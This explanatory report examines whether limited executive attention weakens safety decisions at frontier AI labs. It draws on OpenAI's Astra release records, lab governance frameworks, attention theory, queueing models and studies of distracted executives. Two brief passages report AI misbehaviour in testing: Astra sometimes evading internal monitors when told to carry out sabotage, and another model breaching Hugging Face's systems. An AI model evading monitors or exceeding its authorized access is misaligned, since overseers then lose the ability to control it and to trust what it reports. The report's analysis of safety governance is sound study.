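# Management attention as a scarce resource in frontier AI labs' safety decisions

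## Who makes safety decisions at an AI lab, and why their time matters

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety decisions are about whether to train, test, release, restrict, pause or stop a model, given the harm it might do. Many employees run tests and write drafts, but only a handful of people decide, usually the chief executive and perhaps a senior colleague, with some directors following less closely. Management attention is the hours and concentration these people can give to any one issue, and it is limited because they also have to run the company. If a board fight or a reorganization takes up a month of it, safety review, work on stronger models, or both may suffer.

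### The Astra release, from the tests upward

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published enough about the run-up to show what a release decision involves. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that test material might have leaked into the training data, so they built a second set from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set, and in the process found and used two flaws that were not yet public. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

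OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a lab says it will take a stated action. At Critical, OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The next question was whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, designed to induce models to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

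OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on release day, also reported that Astra had more control over its own written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Somebody had to weigh these findings against the good results and decide that the model could be released. OpenAI did not name the people who advised on or approved the release in either document.

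Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rules for severe risks, sets out the formal decision process. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report, and the planned protections, with evidence of how well they work, into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. After reviewing the safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the protections insufficient and propose better ones.

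All of that is advice, and the CEO, or a person the CEO designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Under Appendix B, the CEO can also decide without the group's participation, so the group has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the CEO and can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision. But Appendix B does not require a release to wait for the committee.

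OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to satisfy Californian and European law, places this committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit. In it, OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and refers back to Appendix B for how it governs deployments. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reads the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring as letting the committee require measures that reduce risk, which is a stronger power than review, though the committee has to notice a problem before it can use it.

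These roles may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Under Appendix B, proposed changes go through the Safety Advisory Group and then to leadership, the same route as a model release.

August 2026 was therefore a busy month for the people at the top of this chain. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks in response. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence that Astra might be Critical as preliminary. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and six days after that, Astra was public. The Financial Times had also reported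 that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, a claim OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The review of Astra may still have been excellent, but OpenAI's announcements give no figure for the hours that anyone with authority spent on it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues, and usually outsiders, comment on it. The report then goes to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any training or release that follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, learn of the decision afterwards.

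The one exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a lab can go ahead because its models add little danger, given the AI systems that other companies already run. Where this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the policy leaves judgment calls about how to interpret it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two people who decide has a large say in whether the overseers get a vote.

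Risk Reports also appear only every three to six months, not with each model. A significantly more capable public model triggers a separate risk analysis. For other releases between reports, the policy's remaining check is the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval.

Google DeepMind has published much less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to DeepMind's framework, which didn't indicate whether those bodies advise or oversee. Outsiders cannot tell from this whose availability a DeepMind release depends on.

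The same assessment allows a rough comparison. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20% on risk governance. For the three labs the scores that bear on decision-making were these:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
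|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% or more |
| Risk committee at management level | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk committee at board level | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

Anthropic's figures refer to its policy before version 3, and the scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The top two rows show the strongest and weakest parts of decision-making across the industry. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or higher on rules for go/no-go decisions, but only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a proper management committee dedicated to risk. (OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90% under a separate heading, for advisory committees.) The labs have mostly written down how these decisions get made, but they leave them to one or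 two very busy people.

### Why the last reader's hours might matter

A CEO may need only ten minutes to make a safety decision if a panel of experts has already read everything and written a sound recommendation.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that people who must answer for a decision have to understand it themselves. In the past, they write, a good safety document was decent evidence that its makers understood the system. They think this link is weakening because pressure for speed reduces scrutiny and AI tools now produce documents that read coherently with no human understanding behind them. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement that they understand enough to decide, and support it by showing that they can explain, predict, challenge and revise the case for safety.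 They have designed tests for this but have not tried them on anyone, so the argument remains conceptual. It fits the amount of material involved. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's testing, the section on severe risks starts on page 71.

A few more terms are needed to state the question properly.

- **Capability work** is research and engineering meant to make models more able or to bring products to market. The large training run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August is an example.
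- **Governance friction** is time and effort that go into approvals, disputes over authority and unclear responsibility. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk and has to win over two more bodies, that is friction, of a deliberate kind. A quarrel over who may fire the CEO is friction that nobody designed.
- **Crowding out** happens when one issue takes time that another would otherwise have received. Suppose a board's safety committee has two hours, spends them on that quarrel, and leaves the Safeguards Report for next month.

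### What turmoil might do

The most common worry is that turmoil reduces safety deliberation. The chains above make this plausible, since no rule at OpenAI will delay a release that a distracted CEO approves after a quick skim. But the testers and the advisory group are not usually part of boardroom disputes and can keep working while their superiors fight. The damage might then be limited to the final approval, unless the turmoil reaches the safety staff too.

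Turmoil may also slow capability work. Launches, budgets and big training runs need executives' approval too, and researchers who expect a change of leadership may wait or leave. If this effect is large, a lab in turmoil could be less dangerous for a while despite reviewing its models badly, because it would build them more slowly. The net effect depends on which work needs more of senior leaders' time. Routine model-building has its own staff and budget and may need little from the CEO in a given month, but an unusual safety decision, such as how to handle the first model to reach Critical, needs a lot. If that is right, turmoil hurts safety review more than it hurts capability work.

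Delay can improve safety when people use the time for safety work. In the Astra case, OpenAI put off parts of the model's development and release for several weeks for safety reasons. It had a list of things to fix, and it used the time to strengthen and test its protections. A delay caused by directors not speaking to each other comes with no such list, and there is no particular reason to expect anyone to use it for safety work. The Astra case is therefore weak evidence that friction in general protects safety by giving people time to think.

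### The priorities explanation

All of this assumes that leaders are short of time. The rival view, the priorities explanation, is that they had enough time for safety but chose to spend it, along with money and computing power, on something else.

Anthropic's own statements suggest that competition affects safety decisions regardless of how much time leaders have. Early in 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's reason, which was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That reason would apply even if leaders had plenty of time. In the policy, Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes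 its safety goals partly to force itself to find the resources.

A shortage of time and a low priority on safety can look identical from outside, since both produce cursory safety reviews. The difference shows when the available time changes but the incentives don't. Suppose a lawsuit ends, or a new deputy takes over half of the CEO's duties, while competition stays as fierce as before. Safety reviews should get longer and deeper if time was the constraint, but they will stay the same if priorities were, because the freed hours will go to products. Similarly, when an executive is away sick, a true shortage of time should delay every decision that needed that person, including product launches. If launches stay on schedule and only the safety review shrinks, someone has chosen to put the launches first.

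Records of individual decisions can help show whether leaders lacked time or gave safety a low priority. A CEO who read a warning, discussed it and overruled it did not lack attention. A warning that sat unread for three weeks is better evidence of a shortage, though weaker than it looks, because people also choose what to leave unread. Busy leaders drop whatever they rank lowest, so a lab can be short of time and also have priorities that determine which work is neglected. The useful question is then how much better the safety decisions would have been if leaders had had more time but the same priorities.

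The evidence on this varies widely in quality. The labs provide published frameworks, postmortems (a lab's own account of what went wrong in an incident), staff accounts, release dates, and records of disputes and reorganizations. These sources are close to the subject, but they cover a few companies that all had several things going on at once. Other sources include theory on how organizations ration attention and accident inquiries from other industries, whose investigators could often demand documents and testimony. The strongest study designs come from outside AI. With thousands of ordinary firms, economists can run natural experiments, which treat an outside event such as an executive's illness as if it had been assigned at random and compare the affected firms with similar unaffected ones. There are too few frontier labs to do this. But the studies of ordinary firms mostly measure outcomes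 like profits and share prices, so applying their findings to the quality of a safety review requires a further argument.

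## Theories of limited attention in organizations

The idea that a manager's attention is a scarce resource goes back to Herbert Simon. In 1947 he argued that people can't weigh every option and every consequence, so organizations steer them towards a few. In a 1971 essay, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2015), he argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

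Most of the burden of information falls on the reader. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether its officials, up to the foreign minister, could read what the printers produced.

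Simon argued that a new department or computer saves the rest of the organization's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks", that is, if it takes in more information than it sends on. By this rule, a lab that hires fifty more safety testers may worsen the shortage of attention at the top. The testers will produce more findings, and unless someone summarizes them, the CEO will have more to read.

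Reading is also only part of paying attention. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who responded to Simon at the time, broke attention into a series of steps: spotting what matters, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. An executive who reads a safety report on a flight and then loses track of it has completed perhaps half of these steps.

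In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon added that daily routine drives out planning. People who have both routine and open-ended tasks tend to do the routine ones first, even when they are not under much time pressure overall. They also tend to favor work with deadlines and clear goals. A product launch has a date and a list of things to do. The question of how to treat the first model to reach a Critical threshold has neither, so it is the kind of work people are likely to put off. A safety review that staff have turned into a checklist should be more likely to get done, but the checklist will not cover whatever is new about the model.

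March and Simon's claim does not fit neatly into either of the two explanations of poor safety decisions. In their account, leaders keep moving on to the next well-defined task, even though they have enough time and have not decided that safety matters less.

### Ocasio's channels

William Ocasio, a management scholar then at Northwestern University, built a theory of how particular problems reach particular managers. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) defines attention as noticing, encoding and interpreting issues and possible answers, and focusing time and effort on them. Ocasio's argument has three steps.

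1. **Limited focus.** Decision-makers can deal with only a few issues at a time, and they act on those. Well-practised tasks are a partial exception. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, while a learner has to concentrate on it.
2. **Dependence on the situation.** What people focus on depends more on where they are than on who they are. Ocasio's evidence is a set of field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered even less where a single piece of litter lay on the ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule.
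3. **Channels.** The company's structure determines which people meet which issues, and in what setting. Ocasio calls these settings channels, and they include meetings, reports and budget requests.

Ocasio's main example of a channel is a committee meeting. If the committee meets in a factory, members are likely to talk about manufacturing problems. The agenda, the length of the meeting, the voting rules and the preceding meeting all affect which issues members take up and how long they spend on them. Even a CEO who does not sit on the board's pay committee can shape what its members consider. He concludes that small differences in channels may greatly change a company's behaviour.

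The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Littering in a car park is very different from approving an AI model, and much of the 1997 article reinterprets other people's findings. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more relevant later study, by Mack and co-authors, of American banks from 2002 to 2010. Banks whose top managers gave focused and consistent attention were more likely to respond to the mortgage crisis by cutting their exposure to real estate loans. But managers who already understood the danger would probably also have paid consistent attention to it, so attention may not have been the cause.

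### What a reorganization should do

Ocasio's theory predicts that some reorganizations will leave a CEO hearing less about safety, even if the CEO has as much time and cares about safety as much as before. Suppose a lab's head of safety meets the CEO for half an hour every Monday. After a reorganization, the head of safety reports to the head of product, who has the Monday meeting instead. Safety warnings now compete with product news for the same half hour, and the head of product, who has a launch to deliver, chooses which to raise.

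The CEO has as much time as before, so nothing has crowded out safety in the ordinary sense. Five more free hours a week would not help much, because the warnings still would not reach the CEO. The lab would have to restore the meeting or create another channel for the warnings.

By the same reasoning, a reorganization should increase attention to safety if it gives the head of safety a standing meeting with the CEO where there was none. The theory therefore does not imply that reorganizations hurt safety in general. The effect depends on which meetings and reports change. An outsider who sees only the new organization chart can easily misjudge this, since a minor reshuffle may abolish a weekly meeting that a dramatic one would leave in place.

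The change should also disrupt work temporarily, including capability work. Staff who used to know without thinking whom to tell about a problem now have to work it out. This disruption should fade as they learn the new arrangements, and they may repair some of the damage themselves. Joseph and colleagues report a case study by Plotnikova and co-authors of the telecommunications company Ericsson, where a restructuring from above had disrupted existing channels. Staff revived some of these channels and made others by combining old channels with new elements. If AI labs are similar, the danger is greatest soon after the change. It will last longer if the people who remember the old channels have left.

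### What to attend to when everyone wants the same thing

Economists have modelled scarce attention more formally. *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (Geanakoplos and Milgrom, 1988; journal version 1991) treats managers as a team with no conflicting objectives. Each manager knows only part of what matters, has to choose what to find out as well as what to do, and may fail to grasp a subtle message. Because all the managers want the same thing, bad priorities cannot explain a bad decision, so the model isolates the effects of limited attention. It will not fit an AI lab well, because the safety team and the sales team want different things.

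Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, use the same team approach to ask how an organization should divide its meeting time. Each person in their model runs one task and receives news about it. That person can respond to the news or stick to a plan that everyone agreed beforehand. Responding helps the task, but it trips up colleagues who have not heard about the change, and telling them takes meeting time. The best degree of responsiveness, from 0 (ignore the news) to 1 (follow it fully), is

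φ / (φ + β(n − 1)(1 − r))

where φ is the importance of responding to news about the task, β is the cost of poor coordination, n is the number of tasks and r is the chance that colleagues get the message. More meeting time raises r, but each extra minute adds less than the last.

Dessein and colleagues show that when time is scarce, organizations should not divide it equally among five equally important tasks. Suppose φ and β are both 1 and there is enough meeting time to communicate the news about one task with 90% probability. Expected losses are 4 units with no meetings, 3.58 if the tasks share the time equally, and 3.49 if one task gets all of it. Concentrating the time works better because attention and initiative reinforce each other. A person whom colleagues listen to is freer to respond to events, which makes listening to that person more worthwhile. Someone whom nobody listens to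 does best by sticking to the plan, so colleagues would learn little by listening.

When tasks differ in importance, the attention they get often depends more on their rank than on the size of the difference. A task that becomes slightly less important can lose all of its attention. So a lab's leaders could care about safety almost as much as about products and still, when pressed for time, give safety nothing beyond the standard procedure. That procedure is fine for predictable work but poorly suited to a model that does something nobody planned for.

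### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and the simplest model in queueing theory, in which cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and are decided one at a time. A safety committee has 40 hours a week and spends an average of 8 hours on each case, so it can handle 5 cases a week. It receives an average of 4. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1 divided by the difference between these rates, or 1/(5 − 4) = 1 week.

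Then a dispute over control of the company takes 15% of the committee's hours. The remaining 34 hours are enough for 4.25 cases a week, so the mean time quadruples from one week to 1/(4.25 − 4) = 4 weeks. To get back to one week, the committee would have to handle 5 cases in 34 hours, which leaves 6.8 hours for each.

| | Hours per week | Hours per review | Cases it can handle per week | Mean time to decision | Average number of open cases |
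|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dispute | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 week | 4 |
| Dispute, full reviews | 34 | 8 | 4.25 | 4 weeks | 16 |
| Dispute, shorter reviews | 34 | 6.8 | 5 | 1 week | 4 |

The same shortage of attention can delay the launch or weaken the review, depending on what people at the lab treat as fixed. If every model must have a full 8-hour review before release, the dispute slows capability work but has little effect on safety. If the launch date is fixed, each review is 72 minutes shorter. OpenAI's rules are closer to the fixed-date arrangement, since they let the CEO decide without waiting for the advisory group or the board's committee.

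The effect is large mostly because the committee was already so busy. If it had received only 2 cases a week, the dispute would have lengthened the mean time from 2.3 days to 3.1. If the dispute had taken 20% of the committee's hours, the committee could have handled exactly as many cases as arrived, and the backlog would have grown without limit.

The 4 weeks are also a long-run average, which a short dispute would not reach. Before the dispute, the committee is busy 80% of the time, so when its capacity drops to 4.25, it clears about 3.4 cases a week at first, while 4 arrive. The backlog grows by 0.6 cases a week, then more slowly as idle time disappears. A month-long dispute would add about two cases, which in this model does little harm if the committee can tolerate delay. A year-long dispute would do far more harm.

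### When overload makes people slower

In the queue model, the committee works at the same pace however much is waiting. Rudolph and Repenning (2002) drop this assumption in *Disaster Dynamics*. They started from the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The crew that caused it had faced a run of ordinary problems: a diverted flight, a limit on their working hours, a runway too narrow for their aircraft, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. A trained crew could have handled any one of these, but they came together.

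In Rudolph and Repenning's simulation, interruptions arrive at a steady rate and pile up until somebody resolves them. A growing pile causes stress. Some stress makes people work faster, which shrinks the pile, but past a tipping point it makes them slower and more prone to error, so the pile and the stress both keep growing.

In tests, the system recovered after the arrival rate rose by 100% for a single minute. After a 120% increase, it appeared to cope for a few minutes and then collapsed permanently, long after the extra load had ended. The closer the system was to full capacity at the start, the smaller the increase needed to make it collapse. In one pair of runs with the same average load, it handled the steadier arrivals without trouble but collapsed when arrivals were more variable.

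Rudolph and Repenning's model is a poor fit for a lab's bad year. They limit it to interruptions that people must resolve within minutes or hours to survive, and they exclude things like annoying emails. The link between stress and performance comes from a century-old experiment with mice and electric shocks, and psychologists still argue over how far it applies. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for acute stress but acknowledge that studies of chronic stress, over weeks or months, often fail to find the pattern. A board dispute causes chronic stress. A CEO can also leave a safety report unread without causing a collapse within hours.

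In the theoretical model, a mistake stays unresolved and creates more work, as when a poor answer after a talk prompts three more questions. A rushed safety review at an AI lab could create more work in the same way if directors or outside testers send it back. If nobody sends it back, the committee saves time, but the lab releases the AI model without correcting the error.

Rudolph and Repenning argue that once people are overloaded, stopping to rethink can make matters worse because problems accumulate in the meantime. Their remedy is to follow rules set in advance. Climbers on Everest, for example, often agree on a time at which everyone must turn back, wherever they are. They can debate the rule at base camp, but they should obey it on the day of the climb. Such rules only work for dangers that somebody foresaw, which limits their use in a lab whose models keep behaving unexpectedly.

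### Decisions by oversight

Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen doubted that problems wait in line for the people who should solve them, as a queue also assumes. In their survey *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien summarize the setting of the trio's 1972 garbage can model as an "organized anarchy" in which people are unsure what they want, do not fully understand how their methods work, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, decision-makers and occasions for a decision arrive in separate streams. Each person can attend to one choice at a time and prefers choices that are nearly settled.

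In such an organization, people seldom make a decision by solving the problems attached to it. Sometimes they decide after the problems have moved to another decision, or before any problem is attached to the decision. Cohen, March and Olsen call the first flight and the second oversight. Oversight could happen at a launch meeting held during a boardroom fight. If the director who usually asks about cyberattacks is on the phone to lawyers and nobody else raises the subject, the launch could be approved in ten minutes.

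In the garbage can model, a dispute may speed up launches by drawing away the people who would have objected, whereas the queue model predicts delayed launches or shorter reviews. A punctual launch therefore doesn't necessarily show that turmoil did no harm.

It is unclear how closely a frontier lab resembles the "organized anarchy" of the garbage can model. Ocasio, who borrowed from the model, thought rules and procedures matter more than its simple version allows. A firm rule against approving a launch without a completed safety report would prevent the most obvious failures, but it would not ensure that anyone at the meeting had read the report.

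### Can't they delegate?

An obvious objection is that busy executives can delegate. OpenAI's rules let the CEO assign a release decision to someone else, and a company with billions of dollars can hire whomever it wants.

In *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore begin with owners who have too little time to use their authority and must delegate it. Their subordinates are also short of time and delegate in turn, which creates a chain of command. Delegation helps by spreading the shortage over more people, but each handover also creates something new to check. Simon's rule applies to deputies too, since one who forwards everything with a covering note saves the CEO no time. Deutsch argued that attention also depends on memory, and a deputy who takes over a review in the middle of a crisis may not know why the last model's safeguards failed.

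These answers work better for a sudden shortage of attention than for a lasting one. A CEO can't train a trusted deputy in the week a board fight breaks out. But if a CEO has been too busy for safety reviews for two years, and has appointed deputies for sales, hiring and data centres during that time, the shortage is largely a choice, and the priorities explanation fits better.

### Making the theory testable

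The more serious objection is that "attention" can explain any failure after the fact. An analyst can blame a lack of attention when leaders miss a warning, and the wrong kind of attention when they discuss it for hours and still get it wrong.

Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles that build on Ocasio's theory and concluded that it had become a "passe-partout", or master key, because scholars used the parts that suited them and ignored the rest. They also point out that many of the findings do not rule out other causes. For example, several studies link the diversity of a top management team to what the company attends to and then to its performance, but a general change of direction could have produced both the new team and the new results.

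Ocasio described his mechanisms as very general and the theory as preliminary. Joseph and colleagues have recently broadened it, arguing that researchers should stop treating attention as a fixed quantity and consider its quality as well, meaning how stable it is, how rich an understanding it gives and how well it is aligned across the organization. This view is probably more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because when managers spent enough time on a problem and still failed, the failure can always be attributed to poor-quality attention.

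Ocasio counts values and incentives among the things that direct attention, which makes attention hard to separate from priorities. In his sense, a CEO who ignores safety because their bonus depends on revenue has an attention problem. With a definition this broad, no evidence could favour attention over priorities as an explanation, or priorities over attention. The two can be compared only if attention is defined narrowly, as hours and concentration.

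With the narrow meaning, the explanations lead to different expectations about a dispute that takes up leaders' time:

| Explanation | Safety reviews during the dispute | Launches during the dispute | After leaders get their hours back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, full reviews required | As thorough, but later | Late | The backlog clears |
| Queue, launch dates fixed | Shorter | On time | Reviews get longer again |
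| Lost channel | Leaders never hear some warnings | Mostly on time | No change until somebody reopens the channel |
| Garbage can | Missing where the usual objectors are busy | On time or early | Objectors return, for later launches |
| Priorities | Already short before the dispute | On time | No change |

Real cases will be messier, because a dispute can take up leaders' time, close a channel and change who is in charge in the same week. Still, a researcher could state in advance which decision-makers lost time, roughly how much, which reviews depended on them and whether the launch date could move. Calendars, agendas and leaders' written questions would be better evidence than people's memories of being distracted.

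The researcher would also have to say what evidence would count against the theory. If a safety committee lost a third of its hours, nobody else took over the work, and its reviews were still as long, as critical and as punctual as before, then its hours were not the constraint. The objection that the quality of its attention must have fallen would be valid only if somebody had said beforehand how to measure that quality.

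## Statistical studies of distracted executives and directors

Natural experiments on management attention use events that take up leaders' time for reasons unrelated to the company's business, such as a CEO's illness or the death of a director's colleague on another board. The leaders have less time for the company, but their incentives stay roughly the same.

### When the CEO is in hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched Danish records of who runs each limited company with records of hospital stays, including their length and cause, for 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012. In effect, they compared years when a firm's CEO was in hospital with other years under the same CEO. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became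 more likely.

The effect persisted when the economists tested three other explanations for it. A failing business could make its CEO ill, so they repeated the analysis with only those illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. CEOs might also put off treatment until business is slow, so they ran it on the deadliest diseases, for which few people would wait. Finally, the CEO of a thriving firm might hurry out of hospital, so they used the share of patients across Denmark with the same condition who had long stays, instead of the CEO's own length of stay.

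People who spend ten days in hospital usually miss far more than ten days of work. Danish employees with no hospital stay miss an average of seven days of work a year, while those who spend four to six days in hospital miss 39. The study therefore measures the effect of losing a CEO for a month or more, and a 5.8% drop in profitability looks fairly modest for an absence that long.

Very short stays seem to do no harm. The same economists' 2012 draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, covered 8,798 firms and gives these averages, before any statistical adjustment:

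| CEO's days in hospital that year | Operating profit as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 5–9 | 8.3% |
| 10–19 | 7.7% |
| 20 or more | 7.9% |

Firms whose CEOs spent two to four days in hospital did about as well as firms with healthy CEOs. If distraction works like illness, a lab should be able to cope when its leaders are distracted for a few days.

Bennedsen and colleagues found an effect about half as large when the patient was another senior manager than when it was the CEO. So other senior managers matter too, but they don't fully replace the CEO.

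The fall in investment suggests that losing a CEO's time slows a company's growth as well as its routine business. At a lab, growth would include capability work. The study has no measure of safety, but CEOs and their deputies try hard to protect profit. If profit suffers when the CEO is away, lower-priority tasks probably suffer more, at least those that need the CEO in person, such as the final decision on an unusual risk.

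The main weakness of this evidence for frontier labs is that it comes from small firms. Average sales in the 2012 sample were about $25 million, and a frontier lab has far more managers to share the work. But the effects were larger in fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated employees, and in firms with concentrated power, including those with no board. Frontier labs are growing fast and employ highly educated people, and power over their release decisions is concentrated.

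Illness also differs from a board fight because it can stop a CEO from making decisions at all. A launch may wait while the CEO is in intensive care, but a CEO who has spent the day with lawyers can still approve it that night. The Danish results may therefore overstate how much a dispute delays safety decisions and understate how much it makes them worse.

### What managers neglect when they are busy

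Time-use surveys give better evidence of how busy leaders divide their time than studies of hospital stays, which show what happens when a leader is absent. Oriana Bandiera and co-authors have surveyed how CEOs spend their days. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos, 2021) describes this work as mainly distinguishing activities with a large private benefit for the CEO, such as meeting outsiders, from activities that mainly help the firm, such as meeting insiders. A CEO's calendar can thus be full partly by choice. If a CEO drops a safety review to give a conference speech, that choice reflects the CEO's priorities, even if there was no free hour that week.

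In *Managing with Style?*, Lo, Brahm and colleagues (2021) compared the choices of managers under different amounts of time pressure at two companies. At a large Japanese retailer, 126 department managers in Tokyo stores divided their time between selling and servicing, which included ordering stock and training staff. At Chile's largest beverage maker, sales managers divided theirs between beer and soft drinks. The two kinds of work were equally important at both companies. The managers reported how much time and effort they gave to each, how much experience they had of it, and how pressed for time they felt.

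Managers under heavy time stress concentrated on the job they knew best, while those with time to spare gave more attention to the job they knew less well. The Chilean sales records showed a similar pattern over 32 months. In hot months, when demand jumped but the sales force stayed about the same size, managers with more experience with beer sold relatively more of it.

Each company used the same pay structure for all its managers, so differences in incentives are unlikely to explain this. Time pressure alone seems to have changed what managers attended to. If so, a lab CEO who rose through product development would pay more attention to products in a busy month, even if they sincerely ranked safety equally high. A CEO who used to run a safety team might pay more attention to safety.

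Lo and colleagues argue that the managers were behaving sensibly. A little attention to an unfamiliar task may produce nothing useful, so a busy manager does better to use it elsewhere. By this logic, a CEO who knows little about biological weapons and has ten minutes for a report on them may be right that reading it would achieve nothing. The sensible responses are to hand the decision to somebody who knows the subject or to postpone it. Approving the model without reading the report also saves the ten minutes, but it leaves nobody having understood the risk.

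Managers reported most of the data on time and stress themselves, the Chilean sales figures measure attention only indirectly, and neither company had anything at stake comparable to a dangerous AI model. But this is some of the only evidence that compares what managers do when they have little time and when they have plenty, while their incentives stay much the same.

### New businesses and old plants

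Companies also create their own distractions. If a lab starts designing chips or buys a hardware company, its leaders have something new and interesting to think about, and the lab's older work may suffer.

Schoar (2002), in *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, studied data on individual American manufacturing plants. When firms diversified, the plants they acquired became more productive, but the plants they already owned became less so, and productivity fell overall. Gomes and Livdan (2002), in *The Performance of Optimally Diversified Firms*, put Schoar's estimate of the fall after diversification at about 2.6%. A popular explanation is the "new toy effect", in which managers shift their focus from the old business to the new one.

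Gomes and Livdan argue that firms tend to look for new businesses when their existing ones are getting worse, so the old plants might have declined anyway. In their mathematical model, managers always act in shareholders' interests and never run short of attention, yet the simulated firms still became less productive after they diversified.

This shows that a new toy effect isn't needed to explain the fall in productivity, but the model does not match the data closely. The simulated fall was 1.3%, half of the real one. In the full simulation, diversified firms were also less productive than other firms on average, whereas in Schoar's data they were more productive. When Gomes and Livdan left out firms with very high market valuations, the model matched Schoar's data on this comparison, but the fall after diversification shrank to 0.7% and was no longer statistically significant. Distracted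 managers may therefore account for some of the loss that Schoar found.

A newer estimate casts doubt on whether there is a loss at all. *The Productivity Effects Of Corporate Diversification* (Bet, 2024) uses a model in which decisions to diversify can affect later productivity, and finds a positive average effect on American manufacturers, with wide variation between units and sectors. The new toy effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of CEOs' hospital stays.

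### Directors with trouble elsewhere

Many directors sit on several boards. When something goes wrong at one company, researchers can test for the effects of distraction at the director's other companies, because the trouble did not start there.

In *Distracted Directors*, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) used directors' deaths to study how busy board members affect share prices. When a director of company A dies, colleagues who sat on a committee with that director have to take on some of the work, while colleagues who sat only on other committees do not. Members of both groups also sit on boards elsewhere, so the economists compared what happened to the share prices of those other companies. This avoids a problem in earlier research, which was that talented people get more board seats, so their talent can hide the harm from being busy.

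The economists studied 2,551 firms linked to 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007. When the death was sudden, firms whose directors had taken over committee work lost an average of 1.55% of their market value, after adjusting for market movements. The comparison firms gained a statistically insignificant 0.19%. Losses were larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, which checks the accounts and is probably the most demanding. Afterwards, the quality of the affected firms' reported earnings declined, and their CEOs extracted more pay.

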